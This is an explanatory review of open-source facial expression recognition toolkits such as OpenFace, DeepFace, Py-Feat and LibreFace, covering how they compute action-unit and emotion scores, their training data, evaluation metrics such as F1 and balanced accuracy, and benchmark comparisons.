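# Open-source facial expression recognition tools: accuracy, demographic bias and use as measures of emotion in research

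## What do OpenFace, DeepFace and similar tools claim to measure?

Facial expression recognition software describes or classifies the expression on a face in a photograph or video. It locates the face and returns numbers, such as how far the lip corners have risen or how closely the face resembles others that people have called "angry". Companies sell some of these programs, while universities and individual developers give others away with their source code. The best-known free ones are OpenFace, a toolkit from the University of Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon University; DeepFace, a Python library by Sefik Serengil; Py-Feat, from Dartmouth College; and LibreFace, from the University of Southern California.

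Psychologists, clinicians and political scientists use the numbers these tools produce to count smiles in an interview, for example, or to compare the expressions of two groups. Some of the numbers describe facial movements and others refer to emotions, and treating the two as interchangeable causes much confusion.

### The Facial Action Coding System

The movement scores use terms from the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), a manual that the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen first published in 1978. The current version dates from 2002. According to the publisher's guide, the Paul Ekman Group's *Facial Action Coding System*, FACS breaks every visible facial movement into components called action units (AUs). In AU1, for example, the middle part of the forehead muscle contracts and lifts the inner corner of the eyebrow (Rosenberg, *FACS Background*). AU4 lowers the brow, AU6 raises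 the cheeks and AU12 pulls up the lip corners. FACS has 33 to 44 AUs, depending on the version (Cohn and De la Torre, 2014, *Automated Face Analysis for Affective Computing*). A coder either marks an AU as present or grades its strength from A to E.

A smile of enjoyment is usually defined as AU6 together with AU12, in which the mouth curves, the cheeks bunch up and wrinkles appear beside the eyes. AU6 and AU7 (the tightening of the eyelids) both narrow the eye, but the wrinkles at the outer corner distinguish them. Cohn and De la Torre point out that the same cheek-raising smile conveys embarrassment when the person lowers the head and turns it aside.

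FACS contains no emotion labels. Coders record which AUs moved. Emotions are inferred afterwards, using separate hypotheses about which combinations go with which feelings. Rosenberg, who trains FACS coders, avoids the word "expression" for what they record because it implies that the face is showing an internal state, and she thinks most facial behaviour probably doesn't.

Researchers turned to software mainly because coding by hand is slow. Learning the system takes 50 to 100 hours of self-study. After that, a coder needs about an hour for each minute of video according to Cheong, Jolly and colleagues (2023), in *Py-Feat*, or 100 minutes according to Rosenberg. At the slower rate, a study with 50 participants and ten minutes of video each would take more than 800 hours of expert time. In *OPENFACE 3.0*, Hu, Mathur and colleagues (2025) timed OpenFace 2.0 at 75 milliseconds per frame on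 an ordinary processor. At that speed, it would process a minute of video at 30 frames a second in a little over two minutes.

Baltrušaitis, Robinson and Morency, in *OpenFace* (2016), complained that commercial alternatives were sometimes prohibitively expensive and that nobody outside the company could inspect their algorithms. A company could also withdraw its product and make published results impossible to reproduce, as had just happened with FACET. Free tools met a need, and their uses have spread well beyond emotion research. Baltrušaitis, Zadeh and colleagues, in *OpenFace 2.0* (2018), list uses in research on depression, post-traumatic stress, schizophrenia and suicidal thoughts, and in cars, education and entertainment. Cheong and colleagues call OpenFace the most widely used open-source program of its kind, though they found psychologists surprisingly slow to adopt automated methods.

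### What each program returns

The four projects claim to measure only some of the same things. In the table, landmarks are points marking the position of the eyes, brows, nose, mouth and jaw, and head pose is the direction the head is turned or tilted. The count of seven emotion labels for LibreFace comes from *OpenAHBU*, in which Wu, Huo and colleagues (2026) compare the existing toolkits with a new one of their own.

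| Program | Action units | Emotion labels | Other output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFace 2.0 | 18 for presence, 17 of them also for intensity | none | landmarks, head pose, gaze |
| OpenFace 3.0 | presence only | 8 | landmarks, gaze |
| DeepFace | none | 7 | estimated age, gender and race; identity matching |
| Py-Feat | 12 in its published tests, as probabilities by default | 7 | landmarks, head pose |
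| LibreFace | 12 for intensity, 5 for presence only | 7 | landmarks |

The seven labels are anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. OpenFace 3.0 adds contempt. Published comparisons are not always accurate about what the tools measure. For example, Hu and colleagues write at one point that Py-Feat has no emotion recognition, but their own summary of models lists it as having this function, and the Py-Feat paper reports tests of it.

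AU scores mean different things in different programs. OpenFace 2.0 and LibreFace estimate intensity on a scale from 0 to 5, while Py-Feat's default model returns the probability that an AU is present. A Py-Feat score of 0.9 for AU12 therefore indicates a high probability of a smile, which may be faint. OpenFace 3.0 dropped intensity estimation, as Wu and colleagues note, and its AU module is trained to predict occurrence. Yet in a small usability trial, Hu and colleagues asked participants to use OpenFace 3.0 to measure the "intensity" of a jaw drop. A laboratory that upgrades from version 2.0 to 3.0 during a project may record two different quantities in the same column.

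The tools also score far fewer AUs than the manual describes. Neither OpenFace 2.0 nor LibreFace scores AU18, the lip pucker, so a pucker is either missed or recorded as something else.

Unlike the other tools, DeepFace is mainly a face-recognition package, used to decide whether two pictures show the same person. Its emotion labels come from an additional module that Serengil and Özpınar (2022) described in *HyperExtended LightFace*. The same module sorts faces into six racial categories (Asian, white, Middle Eastern, Indian, Latino and Black). The DeepFace project page gives an average error of 4.65 years for age and an accuracy of 97.44% for gender, but no figure for emotion.

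Two of the names are ambiguous. *OpenFace* (Amos, Ludwiczuk and Satyanarayanan, 2016) describes a face-recognition library, also from Carnegie Mellon, that identifies people and does not score expressions. The confusion extends to Hu and colleagues, who cite it among earlier facial analysis toolkits. Facebook's research group used the name *DeepFace* (2014) for a neural network that matches faces to identities, trained on four million photographs of more than 4,000 people. Serengil's library can run both of these recognition models under their original names, so a methods section that mentions "DeepFace with the OpenFace model" is referring to identity recognition, not AU scores. From here on, OpenFace means the behaviour toolkit and DeepFace means Serengil's library.

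### Movement, perceived emotion and felt emotion

Suppose a shop assistant smiles at a rude customer. Her lip corners rise (a muscle movement), she looks happy to other customers (a perceived emotion), and she feels annoyed (a felt emotion). A program could be right about one of these and wrong about another.

Cohn and De la Torre similarly distinguish sign-based measurement, where coders describe movements, from message-based measurement, where observers infer an emotion. The idea that the face directly shows what a person feels is, they write, an appealing but problematic assumption. For example, the exaltation of winning a hard match and the rage of losing one can look much alike to someone who does not know who won.

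A program learns to predict its ground truth, the labels its developers use to train and test it. For AUs, these labels mostly come from FACS coders. DISFA, a dataset that several of the tools rely on, contains video of 27 adults. Chang, Yin and colleagues (2023) report in *LibreFace* that two FACS experts graded each AU in it from 0 to 5, so the labels record two trained people's judgments of muscle movement. Other labels come from algorithms. EmotioNet holds about 975,000 images whose AUs were labeled by an algorithm, and a program trained on those labels learns in part to imitate another program.

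The standard source for emotion labels is AffectNet, a collection of around a million pictures gathered by searching the internet for 1,250 emotion-related keywords in six languages. Annotators assigned pictures one of eight labels. Nobody asked the people in the photographs how they felt, so the ground truth is perceived emotion. In collections of posed expressions, the label may instead be the emotion the photographer asked for.

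Developers use inconsistent terms for what their tools measure. Chang and colleagues call the task "facial expression recognition" and Hu and colleagues call it "facial emotion recognition", although both test on AffectNet. Cheong and colleagues are more careful, stating that their detectors rely on third-party judgments and that the label "happy" on a smiling face does not establish that the person is happy. Measuring felt emotion would require another kind of ground truth, such as the person's own report, which the standard emotion labels do not provide.

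The newest toolkit, from Wu and colleagues, goes further than the others in estimating inner states. Its eleven functions include estimates of pain, depression and personality. Wu and colleagues say the pain scores predict the pain that observers perceive. Depression severity usually means a score on a questionnaire that patients fill in themselves, such as the PHQ-9. The program's pain and depression scores can therefore be quite different kinds of evidence about a person's inner state.

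### How to count the errors

The simplest measure of the program's performance is accuracy, the share of all cases in which its output matches the ground truth. Accuracy is misleading when what the program is detecting is rare, as most AUs are in ordinary video.

In a hypothetical video of 1,000 frames, 100 show a smile. A detector finds 70 of the smiles and misses 30. It also reports a smile in 60 of the 900 frames without one, and correctly reports none in the other 840. The table compares it with a useless detector that never reports a smile.

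| Measure | What it is | The detector | Never reports a smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct frames ÷ all frames | 910/1,000 = 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Precision | real smiles ÷ reported smiles | 70/130 = 0.54 | undefined |
| Recall | smiles found ÷ all smiles | 70/100 = 0.70 | 0 |
| F1 score | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 140/230 = 0.61 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and the share of non-smiles left alone | (0.70 + 0.93)/2 = 0.82 | 0.50 |

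An accuracy of 91% sounds excellent, but it is one point better than doing nothing. The F1 score of 0.61 shows the trouble, since almost half of the reported smiles are false. *Infant AFAR*, which presents an AU detector for babies, gives the formula in a convenient form:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here TP is the number of smiles found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of smiles missed. The formula does not include the 840 frames that the detector correctly marked as having no smile, so a long stretch of easy, smile-free video cannot inflate the score.

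F1 has a weakness too, because it changes with the base rate, the share of frames that contain the AU. Suppose the same detector processes 1,000 frames, 500 of which show a smile, and it finds 70% of the smiles and raises false alarms at the same rate as before. Its F1 rises from 0.61 to 0.79 although the detector has not changed, while its balanced accuracy stays at 0.82. F1 scores from two datasets are therefore hard to compare unless the base rates are similar. For this sort of reason, *Assessing Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems for Analyzing Cross-Domain Facial Expression Databases*, which compares OpenFace with two other programs, uses the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that the program gives a higher score to a random frame with the AU than to a random frame without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

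Emotion labels and AU intensities need different measures of performance. When a program must choose one of eight emotions, developers often report accuracy, and guessing would score 12.5% if all eight were equally common. Overall accuracy can hide the fact that a program does well on happiness but badly on fear, so *A Survey of Automatic Facial Micro-Expression Analysis* recommends a confusion matrix, a table of which labels the program mistakes for which. For AU intensity, Chang and colleagues report the correlation between the program's scores and the coders' grades. A program that scored every face exactly one point too high would still correlate perfectly with the coders, because correlation ignores constant offsets.

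An offset like that is harmless while it applies to everyone alike. It stops being harmless when it applies to one group and not to another, and then the program lacks measurement invariance, the property that the same expression gets the same score whichever group the person belongs to. Stated in terms of probability, once the true expression is known, the group should tell us nothing further about the score:

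$$P(\text{score} \mid \text{expression}, \text{group}) = P(\text{score} \mid \text{expression})$$

None of the measures in the table can detect a failure of invariance when developers calculate them for everyone together. Suppose that the 1,000 frames come equally from two groups, with 50 smiles in each, and that the detector finds 42 of the smiles in one group and 28 in the other, with the 60 false alarms split evenly. The overall accuracy is still 91% and the F1 is still 0.61, but the program counts 72 smiles in one group and 58 in the other, even though both smiled equally often.

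## How does the software turn a picture of a face into scores?

All of these tools turn video into scores in several steps, and an uneven count of smiles like this one can arise at more than one of them. The tools first find the face, and most then locate its parts, straighten and rescale it, and reduce it to a list of numbers. A classifier then produces the score that the researcher analyzes. Each step uses the previous step's output without checking it.

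In one frame of an imaginary video interview, a woman sits a little left of center with her head tilted, and she has just begun to smile.

### OpenFace 1 and 2.0

OpenFace 2.0 starts with MTCNN, a neural network that returns a rectangle around the face. OpenFace 1 used a detector from the dlib software library, which missed faces in profile and faces largely hidden behind a hand, so Baltrušaitis and colleagues replaced it. For most frames of a video, OpenFace starts from the previous frame's landmarks instead of running the detector. A small separate network checks that the landmarks still fit a face, and if they don't, the detector runs again.

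Inside the rectangle OpenFace places 68 landmarks, using two models together. One consists of "patch experts", small networks that each know what the surroundings of a single landmark look like, such as the left corner of the mouth, and score the nearby pixels for how well they match. The other describes which arrangements of landmarks make a possible face. Baltrušaitis, Mahmoud and Robinson, in *Cross-dataset learning and person-specific normalisation for automatic Action Unit detection*, give it in this form:

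$$x_i = s\,R\,(\bar{x}_i + \Phi_i\,p) + t$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the position of landmark $i$ on an average three-dimensional face. The list $p$ (34 numbers in OpenFace) describes how this face differs from the average, and $\Phi_i$ converts those numbers into a shift of landmark $i$. Then $R$ turns the head, $s$ sets its size and $t$ moves it into place in the picture. OpenFace searches for the values of $p$, $R$, $s$ and $t$ that put the landmarks where the patch experts find good matches, while keeping $p$ to values that give realistic face shapes.

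This means hidden landmarks get coordinates too. If the woman rests her chin on her hand, the shape model estimates the position of her chin from the rest of her face. Small faces are also a problem, and Baltrušaitis and colleagues got the best results when the face measured at least 100 pixels from ear to ear.

OpenFace then aligns the face by rotating, shifting and rescaling it to fit an image of 112 by 112 pixels, with the pupils 45 pixels apart, and blacks out everything outside the face. For this step it uses only landmarks that stay fairly still during expressions, because otherwise a dropped jaw would shrink the whole aligned face. Alignment undoes the woman's head tilt but would not undo a turn to the side, because rotating a flat picture cannot bring the far cheek back into view.

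The program then describes the square by its edges, using a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG). It divides the square into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and records, for each neighborhood, how strongly edges run in each direction. The fold from the nose to the corner of the mouth deepens when someone smiles, so the diagonal edges there get stronger. The full description has 12 × 12 × 31 = 4,464 numbers.

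Many of those numbers rise and fall together, so principal component analysis (PCA) can describe a face with fewer of them. It finds the patterns along which a collection of faces varies most, and describes each new face by how much of each pattern it contains. Baltrušaitis and colleagues kept enough patterns in OpenFace 1 to preserve 95% of the variation, which cut 4,464 numbers to 1,391. PCA ranks patterns by how much of the variation they account for, whether or not they help tell one AU from another, so the discarded 5% could include a faint movement that a human coder would notice.

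To these numbers OpenFace adds the landmark shape. The result is a list $x$ of well over a thousand numbers, and each AU has its own set of weights $w$ and its own constant $b$:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot x + b$$

To detect whether an AU is present, a linear support vector machine reports the AU when the score is above zero. Training picks the weights that leave the widest gap between frames with the AU and frames without it. To estimate its intensity, support vector regression turns a similar weighted sum into a number from 0 to 5.

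In the experiments on which OpenFace builds, Baltrušaitis, Mahmoud and Robinson balanced the training data for each AU by discarding frames without it until half of the remaining frames contained it. This greatly improved F1 for rare AUs in one dataset. But a detector trained this way probably raises more false alarms in an ordinary interview, where most AUs are absent most of the time. According to *Action Units*, a page of OpenFace's documentation, the presence and intensity models were trained separately on slightly different datasets, so their outputs can contradict each other. For example, the presence column may show 0 for AU12 in our frame while the intensity column shows more than 1.

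### Subtracting a person's typical face

Some people's mouths turn up at rest, and some people's brows sit low. A classifier that didn't adjust for this would always score one person as smiling faintly and another as frowning. Such a constant offset breaks measurement invariance if it is more common in one group. The obvious remedy is to use a picture of each person's neutral face as a baseline, but researchers often don't have one.

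OpenFace makes do with the person's typical face. For each number in $x$ it takes the median over the video, and it subtracts this list of medians, $m$, from every frame. Because the classifier is linear, the effect for a given set of weights is easy to write down:

$$w \cdot (x - m) + b = (w \cdot x + b) - w \cdot m$$

The last term is a constant for each person, so in effect everyone gets a personal threshold for each AU.

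OpenFace also corrects the intensity scores after the regression. It subtracts a low percentile of the person's scores from all of them, assuming that a long recording contains moments when the AU is absent. Baltrušaitis and colleagues added this step to OpenFace 1 because predictions could be too high or too low throughout a video. They illustrate the problem with AU12 scores from DISFA that differ from the coders' grades by a constant amount.

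The median correction can greatly improve detection of some AUs. Baltrušaitis, Mahmoud and Robinson trained detectors with and without it. In SEMAINE, a set of recorded conversations, the correction raised F1 from 0.15 to 0.44 for AU17 (the chin raiser), but only from 0.58 to 0.61 for AU12. They concluded that AUs 2, 4, 9, 15, 17 and 20 seem to require knowledge of the neutral face, while a detector can recognize AUs 6, 7, 10 and 12 fairly well without it. Their average gain, from 0.33 to 0.46, covers only the cases in which the correction clearly helped. When they trained on three datasets together and tested three AUs on all of them, F1 was 0.49 both with and without the correction.

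The correction depends on the person looking neutral in most frames. Suppose one number in $x$ measures the height of the woman's lip corners, and is 0.4 at rest and 1.0 when she smiles. The table shows what happens if she smiles for a fifth of the interview, and if she smiles for three fifths of it because she is nervous or very polite.

| Share of frames with a smile | Median | Smile after correction | Resting face after correction |
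|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.0 | 0 | −0.6 |

In the second interview, OpenFace misses her smile and gives her resting face the value of a mouth pulled down. The percentile correction fails similarly. If she smiles throughout and her raw intensity scores never drop below 2, OpenFace subtracts about 2 from all of them.

There is evidence that this happens with real data. BP4D is a collection of videos of people doing tasks designed to provoke emotion, and neutral frames are not in the majority. An AU17 detector trained on SEMAINE had an F1 of 0.55 on BP4D without the correction and 0.10 with it. For AU12, F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.67.

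A median from a short clip is also less reliable. OpenFace's guide for developers, *API calls*, recommends the corrected ("dynamic") models when there are roughly 300 frames or more of a person (ten seconds at 30 frames a second), including some neutral ones. In live use, the median covers only the frames so far, so the baseline is less reliable in the first seconds of a webcam session than if the same footage were processed afterwards.

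With a single photograph, there is nothing to subtract, so OpenFace uses uncorrected ("static") models, which its documentation describes as less accurate. It also uses them for videos with several people, because it cannot match faces from one frame to the next. For a video in which someone holds one expression throughout, the documentation advises switching the correction off with the "-au_static" setting. Because the correction is on by default for videos of one person, a researcher has to know about the problem to switch it off.

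OpenFace 2.2 is still available, and other developers have begun to copy it. Scores from an unofficial Python version on PyPI, *Pure Python OpenFace 2.2 AU extraction with CLNF landmark refinement*, correlate closely with the original's (0.97 on average), but two laboratories that both report "OpenFace 2.2" may not have run identical software.

### OpenFace 3.0

The 2025 version uses little of the technology in earlier versions. It relies entirely on neural networks, one of which is used for several tasks at once.

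A compact version of the detector RetinaFace finds the woman's face and aligns it. A landmark network then produces a heatmap for each landmark, bright where the landmark probably lies, and converts it into a pair of coordinates. Another network, EfficientNet, reduces the aligned face to a list of general features. Hu and colleagues started from a copy of EfficientNet already trained to recognize people's identities and retrained it for the new tasks. This starting point is slightly odd, because a good identity recognizer should be unaffected by changes of expression. The program combines the features with the landmarks and passes them to three branches, for AUs, gaze and emotion.

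The AU branch gives each AU its own list of numbers. For each face, the program compares these lists and builds a new graph whose nodes are the AUs, with stronger links between AUs whose lists are more alike. It then updates each AU's list using its neighbors' lists and calculates a presence score from the result.

The graph uses the tendency of facial movements to occur together. A cheek raise (AU6) often accompanies a lip-corner pull (AU12), so evidence for AU12 can help the program decide about an unclear AU6. This may well make the program more accurate on average, but it is a drawback for a psychologist who wants to know whether the cheeks rose *as well as* the lip corners, because the AU6 score may partly reflect movement of the mouth.

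The emotion branch is a single layer that chooses among AffectNet's eight labels. The design that Hu and colleagues describe does not compare a frame with other frames of the same person, so it has no counterpart to the median correction. It therefore avoids the failures described above, but it also doesn't correct for a face that looks stern at rest, which will look stern in every frame.

Training one network for several tasks raises the problem of how to add up the errors. The loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible, is on a different scale for each task. If the gaze loss is 8 and the AU loss is 0.5, a plain sum would push the network to work on gaze and neglect AUs. Hu and colleagues therefore give each task $k$ an adjustable number $\sigma_k^2$, which they treat as the task's uncertainty, and minimize

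$$\sum_k \left( \frac{L_k}{2\sigma_k^2} + \log \sigma_k^2 \right)$$

A large $\sigma_k^2$ shrinks a task's share of the total. The logarithm stops the network from making every $\sigma_k^2$ enormous and ignoring all the tasks. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_k^2$ to zero shows where the balance lies:

$$-\frac{L_k}{2\sigma_k^4} + \frac{1}{\sigma_k^2} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma_k^2 = \frac{L_k}{2}$$

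At that point the weight on each task is $1/L_k$. Gaze, with a loss of 8, gets a weight of 1/8, and AUs, with a loss of 0.5, get a weight of 2, so both weighted losses equal 1. Each task then adds $1 + \log(L_k/2)$ to the total, so halving any task's loss lowers the total by the same amount.

The word "uncertainty" could mislead users, because each $\sigma_k^2$ belongs to a task and is the same for every picture. It doesn't measure how reliable the score is for one dark or blurry frame. Compared with training on all tasks without the weighting, training with it raised emotion accuracy from 0.56 to 0.60 and reduced gaze error, but slightly lowered F1 for AUs. In their summary of the results, Hu and colleagues quote the AU scores of the unweighted version and the gaze and emotion scores of the weighted one.

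### DeepFace

The DeepFace project page lists nine families of face detectors for the current release, 0.0.104. OpenCV is the default, but the page rates RetinaFace as the best. Two studies that both used DeepFace may therefore have analyzed different sets of faces. *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance* (Li, Yeh and Huang, 2023) reports using RetinaFace with DeepFace version 0.0.79, which makes the analysis possible to repeat.

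After detection, the emotion module turns the picture of the face gray and shrinks it to 48 by 48 pixels, as shown in a copy of its code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. If the woman's face is 200 pixels wide in the video, a 3-pixel-wide wrinkle at the corner of her eye, the sign that separates AU6 from AU7, becomes less than one pixel wide.

Serengil described the network in a blog post, *Facial Expression Recognition with Keras* (2018). Five convolutional layers slide small filters over the picture. The early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and the later ones to combinations of them. Pooling layers between them shrink the result to 128 numbers, which pass through two fully connected layers of 1,024 units each and then an output layer with one unit per label. Based on the layer sizes in the post, the network has about 1.5 million parameters (adjustable weights),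 compared with 29.4 million in OpenFace 3.0.

The output layer gives each label a raw score $z$, which can be any number. A function called softmax converts the seven raw scores into shares:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{7} e^{z_j}}$$

DeepFace reports the shares as percentages, and they always add up to 100.

### What "62% angry" means

Such a percentage does not measure how angry the person is or how likely the person is to be angry, and some invented scores show why.

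| | Angry | Sad | Neutral | Fear | Disgust | Surprise | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face A, raw score | 4.13 | 2.89 | 2.48 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Face B, raw score | 1.13 | −0.11 | −0.52 | −1.61 | −2.31 | −3 | −3 |
| Either face, after softmax | 62% | 18% | 12% | 4% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Every raw score for face B is 3 lower than for face A, but the percentages are identical because softmax uses only the differences between a face's raw scores. Any information in the overall level of those scores is lost.

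A stronger expression can even get a lower percentage. A man with a slight frown might score 80% angry if his face resembles none of the other six categories. Another man, shouting in fury with his eyes wide open, might score 50% angry and 45% afraid, because wide eyes are also common in pictures labelled "fear". The percentages show how well each label fits the picture relative to the others, and don't measure the intensity of the expression, which a FACS coder grades from A to E.

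Because the seven scores must add up to 100%, a rise in one lowers the others. If the woman in the interview starts to smile and her happiness score goes from 10% to 40%, the other six scores must fall by a total of 30 percentage points, even if nothing above her mouth has moved. A study that reports "more happiness and less sadness" in one condition may therefore have counted one change twice.

Serengil trained the network on FER-2013, a collection of 48-by-48-pixel pictures, each with one emotion label and marked for training or testing. The collection includes no rating of strength and no report from the person pictured. At best, then, a score of 62% for "angry" could mean that 62 in 100 pictures like this one are labelled "angry" in FER-2013, not that the person has a 62% chance of feeling angry.

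Even that modest reading requires the scores to be calibrated, meaning that labels with a score of 62% are correct 62% of the time. Serengil's own results suggest the scores are not calibrated. On the test pictures, the network's top choice matched the label 57% of the time, but its average loss, the negative logarithm of the share it gave to the correct label, was 2.28. Giving every label one seventh, regardless of the picture, would produce a better loss of $\ln 7 = 1.95$. The network's loss is higher because it tends to be very confident when it is wrong. DeepFace loads a weights file with the same name as the one that accompanied the post. The file may come from a different training run, but its calibration would still need to be checked.

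The same post includes the full table of which labels the network confused. The network classified 410 test pictures as angry, and 214 of them, or 52%, had that label. Another 65 had the label "sad", 45 "fear" and 45 "neutral". The share would change again in material with a different mix of expressions. A quarter of the test pictures had the label "happy" and fewer than 2% "disgust", and there is no reason to expect the same mix in a parliamentary debate or a therapy session.

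OpenFace 3.0's emotion scores are even harder to read as probabilities. Hu and colleagues made errors on rare labels count for more during training. This is a sensible way to improve recognition of rare emotions such as contempt or disgust, but it shifts the scores away from how often each emotion appears in AffectNet.

### Py-Feat and LibreFace

To score AUs, Cheong and colleagues followed OpenFace in having Py-Feat compute HOG features from the area inside the landmarks and compress them with PCA. Unlike OpenFace, Py-Feat then uses XGBoost as its default classifier, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The developers preferred it to their support vector machine because it returns probabilities rather than just a yes or no.

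Py-Feat scores emotions with the Residual Masking Network, a much deeper convolutional network than DeepFace's. The "masking blocks" in Py-Feat's network give more weight to some regions of the face than to others.

Cheong and colleagues tested which parts of the face the AU classifiers use by covering regions with black patches and measuring how far performance fell. Covering the eyes harmed detection of the brow and eyelid AUs, as expected, but covering the mouth harmed detection of AU4, the lowering of the brow. The AU4 detector must therefore use the lower face too, presumably because frowns and certain mouth shapes occurred together in its training pictures. So one AU can affect another's score even without a graph like the one in OpenFace 3.0.

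LibreFace uses distillation, in which a large network learns the task first and a smaller one then learns to reproduce the large network's internal features. The smaller network runs faster and keeps much of the accuracy. Hu and colleagues report that LibreFace has 22.5 million parameters and was the fastest of the four toolkits they timed, at 33 milliseconds per frame. It aligns the face using five landmarks instead of 68.

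### What the tools learned from

| Program and task | Training data | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFace 2.0, face detection | WIDER FACE, CelebA | position of the face |
| OpenFace 2.0, landmarks | Multi-PIE, LFPW, Helen, Menpo | position of each landmark |
| OpenFace 2.0, AUs | DISFA, SEMAINE, BP4D, UNBC-McMaster, Bosphorus, FERA 2011 | human coders' judgments of AUs |
| OpenFace 3.0, landmarks | 300W, WFLW | position of each landmark |
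| OpenFace 3.0, AUs | DISFA, BP4D | human coders' judgments of AUs |
| OpenFace 3.0, emotions | AffectNet | annotators' choice of one label in eight |
| OpenFace 3.0, gaze | MPIIGaze, Gaze360 | direction of gaze |
| DeepFace, emotions | FER-2013 | one label in seven |

According to Cheong and colleagues, Py-Feat's emotion detectors were trained on a mixture of posed and naturally elicited expressions, and none of its models were trained on the datasets used to test them. LibreFace gives intensity scores for the 12 AUs that coders graded in DISFA.

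An annotator can label an emotion at a glance, and the emotion collections run from tens of thousands of pictures to a million. AU labels need trained coders working frame by frame, so the AU collections have many frames but few people. DISFA has over 130,000 frames of 27 people. At four minutes per person, that is less than two hours of video, though Hu and colleagues list it as 27 hours. The three datasets behind OpenFace 1 contain 99 people altogether in the portions that Baltrušaitis, Mahmoud and Robinson used.

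The AU datasets also use different thresholds for counting a movement as present. In those early experiments, a trace of a movement (grade A) was enough in DISFA and SEMAINE, while BP4D required grade B. A detector trained on all three therefore learns from data in which the same barely visible smile is labelled present in one video and absent in another.

### Where errors enter

The software can fail at the first step by missing the face in a frame. This is the easiest error to notice because it leaves a gap in the data. Researchers who drop those frames are studying only the faces the software detected.

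The missing faces are unlikely to be a random selection. In their main analysis, Li and colleagues left out nine pictures for which DeepFace returned no result, rather than count them as errors. Their tables show that six of the nine were of older adults, who appeared in only 88 of the 465 East Asian pictures, and that seven were happy faces. With so few pictures this may be chance, but an accuracy figure that leaves out missed faces will be too high for any program that misses the difficult ones.

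Misplaced landmarks are hard to spot because the program still returns a full row of normal-looking scores. OpenFace 2.0 uses the landmarks to align the face, which determines which part of the face falls in each HOG cell. A cell is 8 pixels wide and the pupils are 45 pixels apart, so an alignment error of 8 pixels, less than a fifth of the distance between the pupils, moves every feature into the neighboring cell. The classifier then applies the weight meant for the fold beside the mouth to a patch of cheek. It also uses the landmarks directly as a measure of face shape, so the same mistake affects both types of input.

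An error in the neutral baseline affects scores throughout a recording. An experiment might film each participant watching a comedy and then a documentary, and save the two recordings as separate files. OpenFace computes a separate baseline for each file. If participants smile through most of the comedy, OpenFace treats the smile as their resting face and subtracts it, so the difference that the experiment was meant to detect shrinks or disappears. Saving both recordings as one file would give the same faces different scores.

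The last error comes from the forced choice of label. DeepFace must divide its 100% among seven categories even when the woman is chewing, wincing in pain or halfway through a word, because it has no category for "something else" or "cannot tell". Adding categories changes which expressions are mislabelled but still forces a choice. OpenFace 3.0 can label a sneer as contempt, but DeepFace has no contempt category and must use another label, perhaps disgust or anger, and may give it a high percentage.

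## How accurate are the tools on standard test sets?

When developers test a program on labeled pictures, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the cause was a misplaced landmark, a bad baseline or a forced choice of label. The usual test sets for AUs are DISFA and BP4D, both recorded under controlled laboratory conditions.

### Action units on DISFA and BP4D

Hu and colleagues report average F1 scores of 0.50 on DISFA and 0.53 on BP4D for OpenFace 2.0, 0.54 and 0.55 for Py-Feat, and 0.61 and 0.62 for LibreFace. A larger network built only for AUs reached 0.66 on both datasets. Hu and colleagues give three sets of results for OpenFace 3.0, one for each way of training it.

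| How they trained OpenFace 3.0 | F1, DISFA | F1, BP4D | Emotion accuracy, AffectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each task | 0.56 | 0.57 | 59% |
| All tasks together | 0.60 | 0.62 | 56% |
| All tasks together, with uncertainty weights | 0.59 | 0.59 | 60% |

The headline figures for OpenFace 3.0 (0.60 and 0.62 for AUs and 60% for emotion) combine results from the last two rows of the table. Its best AU figures only match LibreFace's, to within 0.01.

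In November 2026, Wu and colleagues published a test of the toolkit versions that users can download. They ran each toolkit on the same frames from DISFA (9 of its 27 people) and BP4D (14 of its 41), and on four more datasets. The toolkits included their own, OpenAHBU, and LibreFace 2.0, which succeeds LibreFace and was trained partly on synthetic faces.

| Program | DISFA, Hu and colleagues | DISFA, Wu and colleagues | BP4D, Hu and colleagues | BP4D, Wu and colleagues | Average over six datasets, Wu and colleagues |
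|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFace 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| OpenFace 3.0 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Py-Feat | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| LibreFace | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| LibreFace 2.0 | – | 0.34 | – | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| OpenAHBU | – | 0.74 | – | 0.67 | 0.55 |

The two papers report similar results for Py-Feat and LibreFace but different results for the two versions of OpenFace. OpenFace 3.0 does much better on DISFA than its developers reported, but its score on BP4D is less than half their figure.

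A score of 0.28 is very low. A detector that reported an AU in every frame would have perfect recall, and its precision would equal the base rate $p$, so that

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

If an AU is present in 16% of frames, a detector that marks it as present in every frame would get an F1 of 0.28 without analysing the face. The released version of OpenFace 3.0 returns only the eight AUs in the standard DISFA test. The developers may have released a model fitted mainly to DISFA, but Wu and colleagues don't give a reason.

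OpenFace 2.0 (2018) and OpenFace 3.0 (2025) have low average scores over six datasets, at 0.39 and 0.38. OpenAHBU scores much higher, but its developers ran the comparison and had trained it on other pictures from all six datasets.

### Why the rankings change

Cheong and colleagues, who developed Py-Feat, found that OpenFace outperformed it in their own test, with an average F1 of 0.57 to 0.52. They are unlikely to have favored a rival tool. Hu and colleagues report the opposite order in a newer comparison, but the order in their results also depends on the dataset. Py-Feat leads OpenFace 2.0 on DISFA and trails it badly on BP4D.

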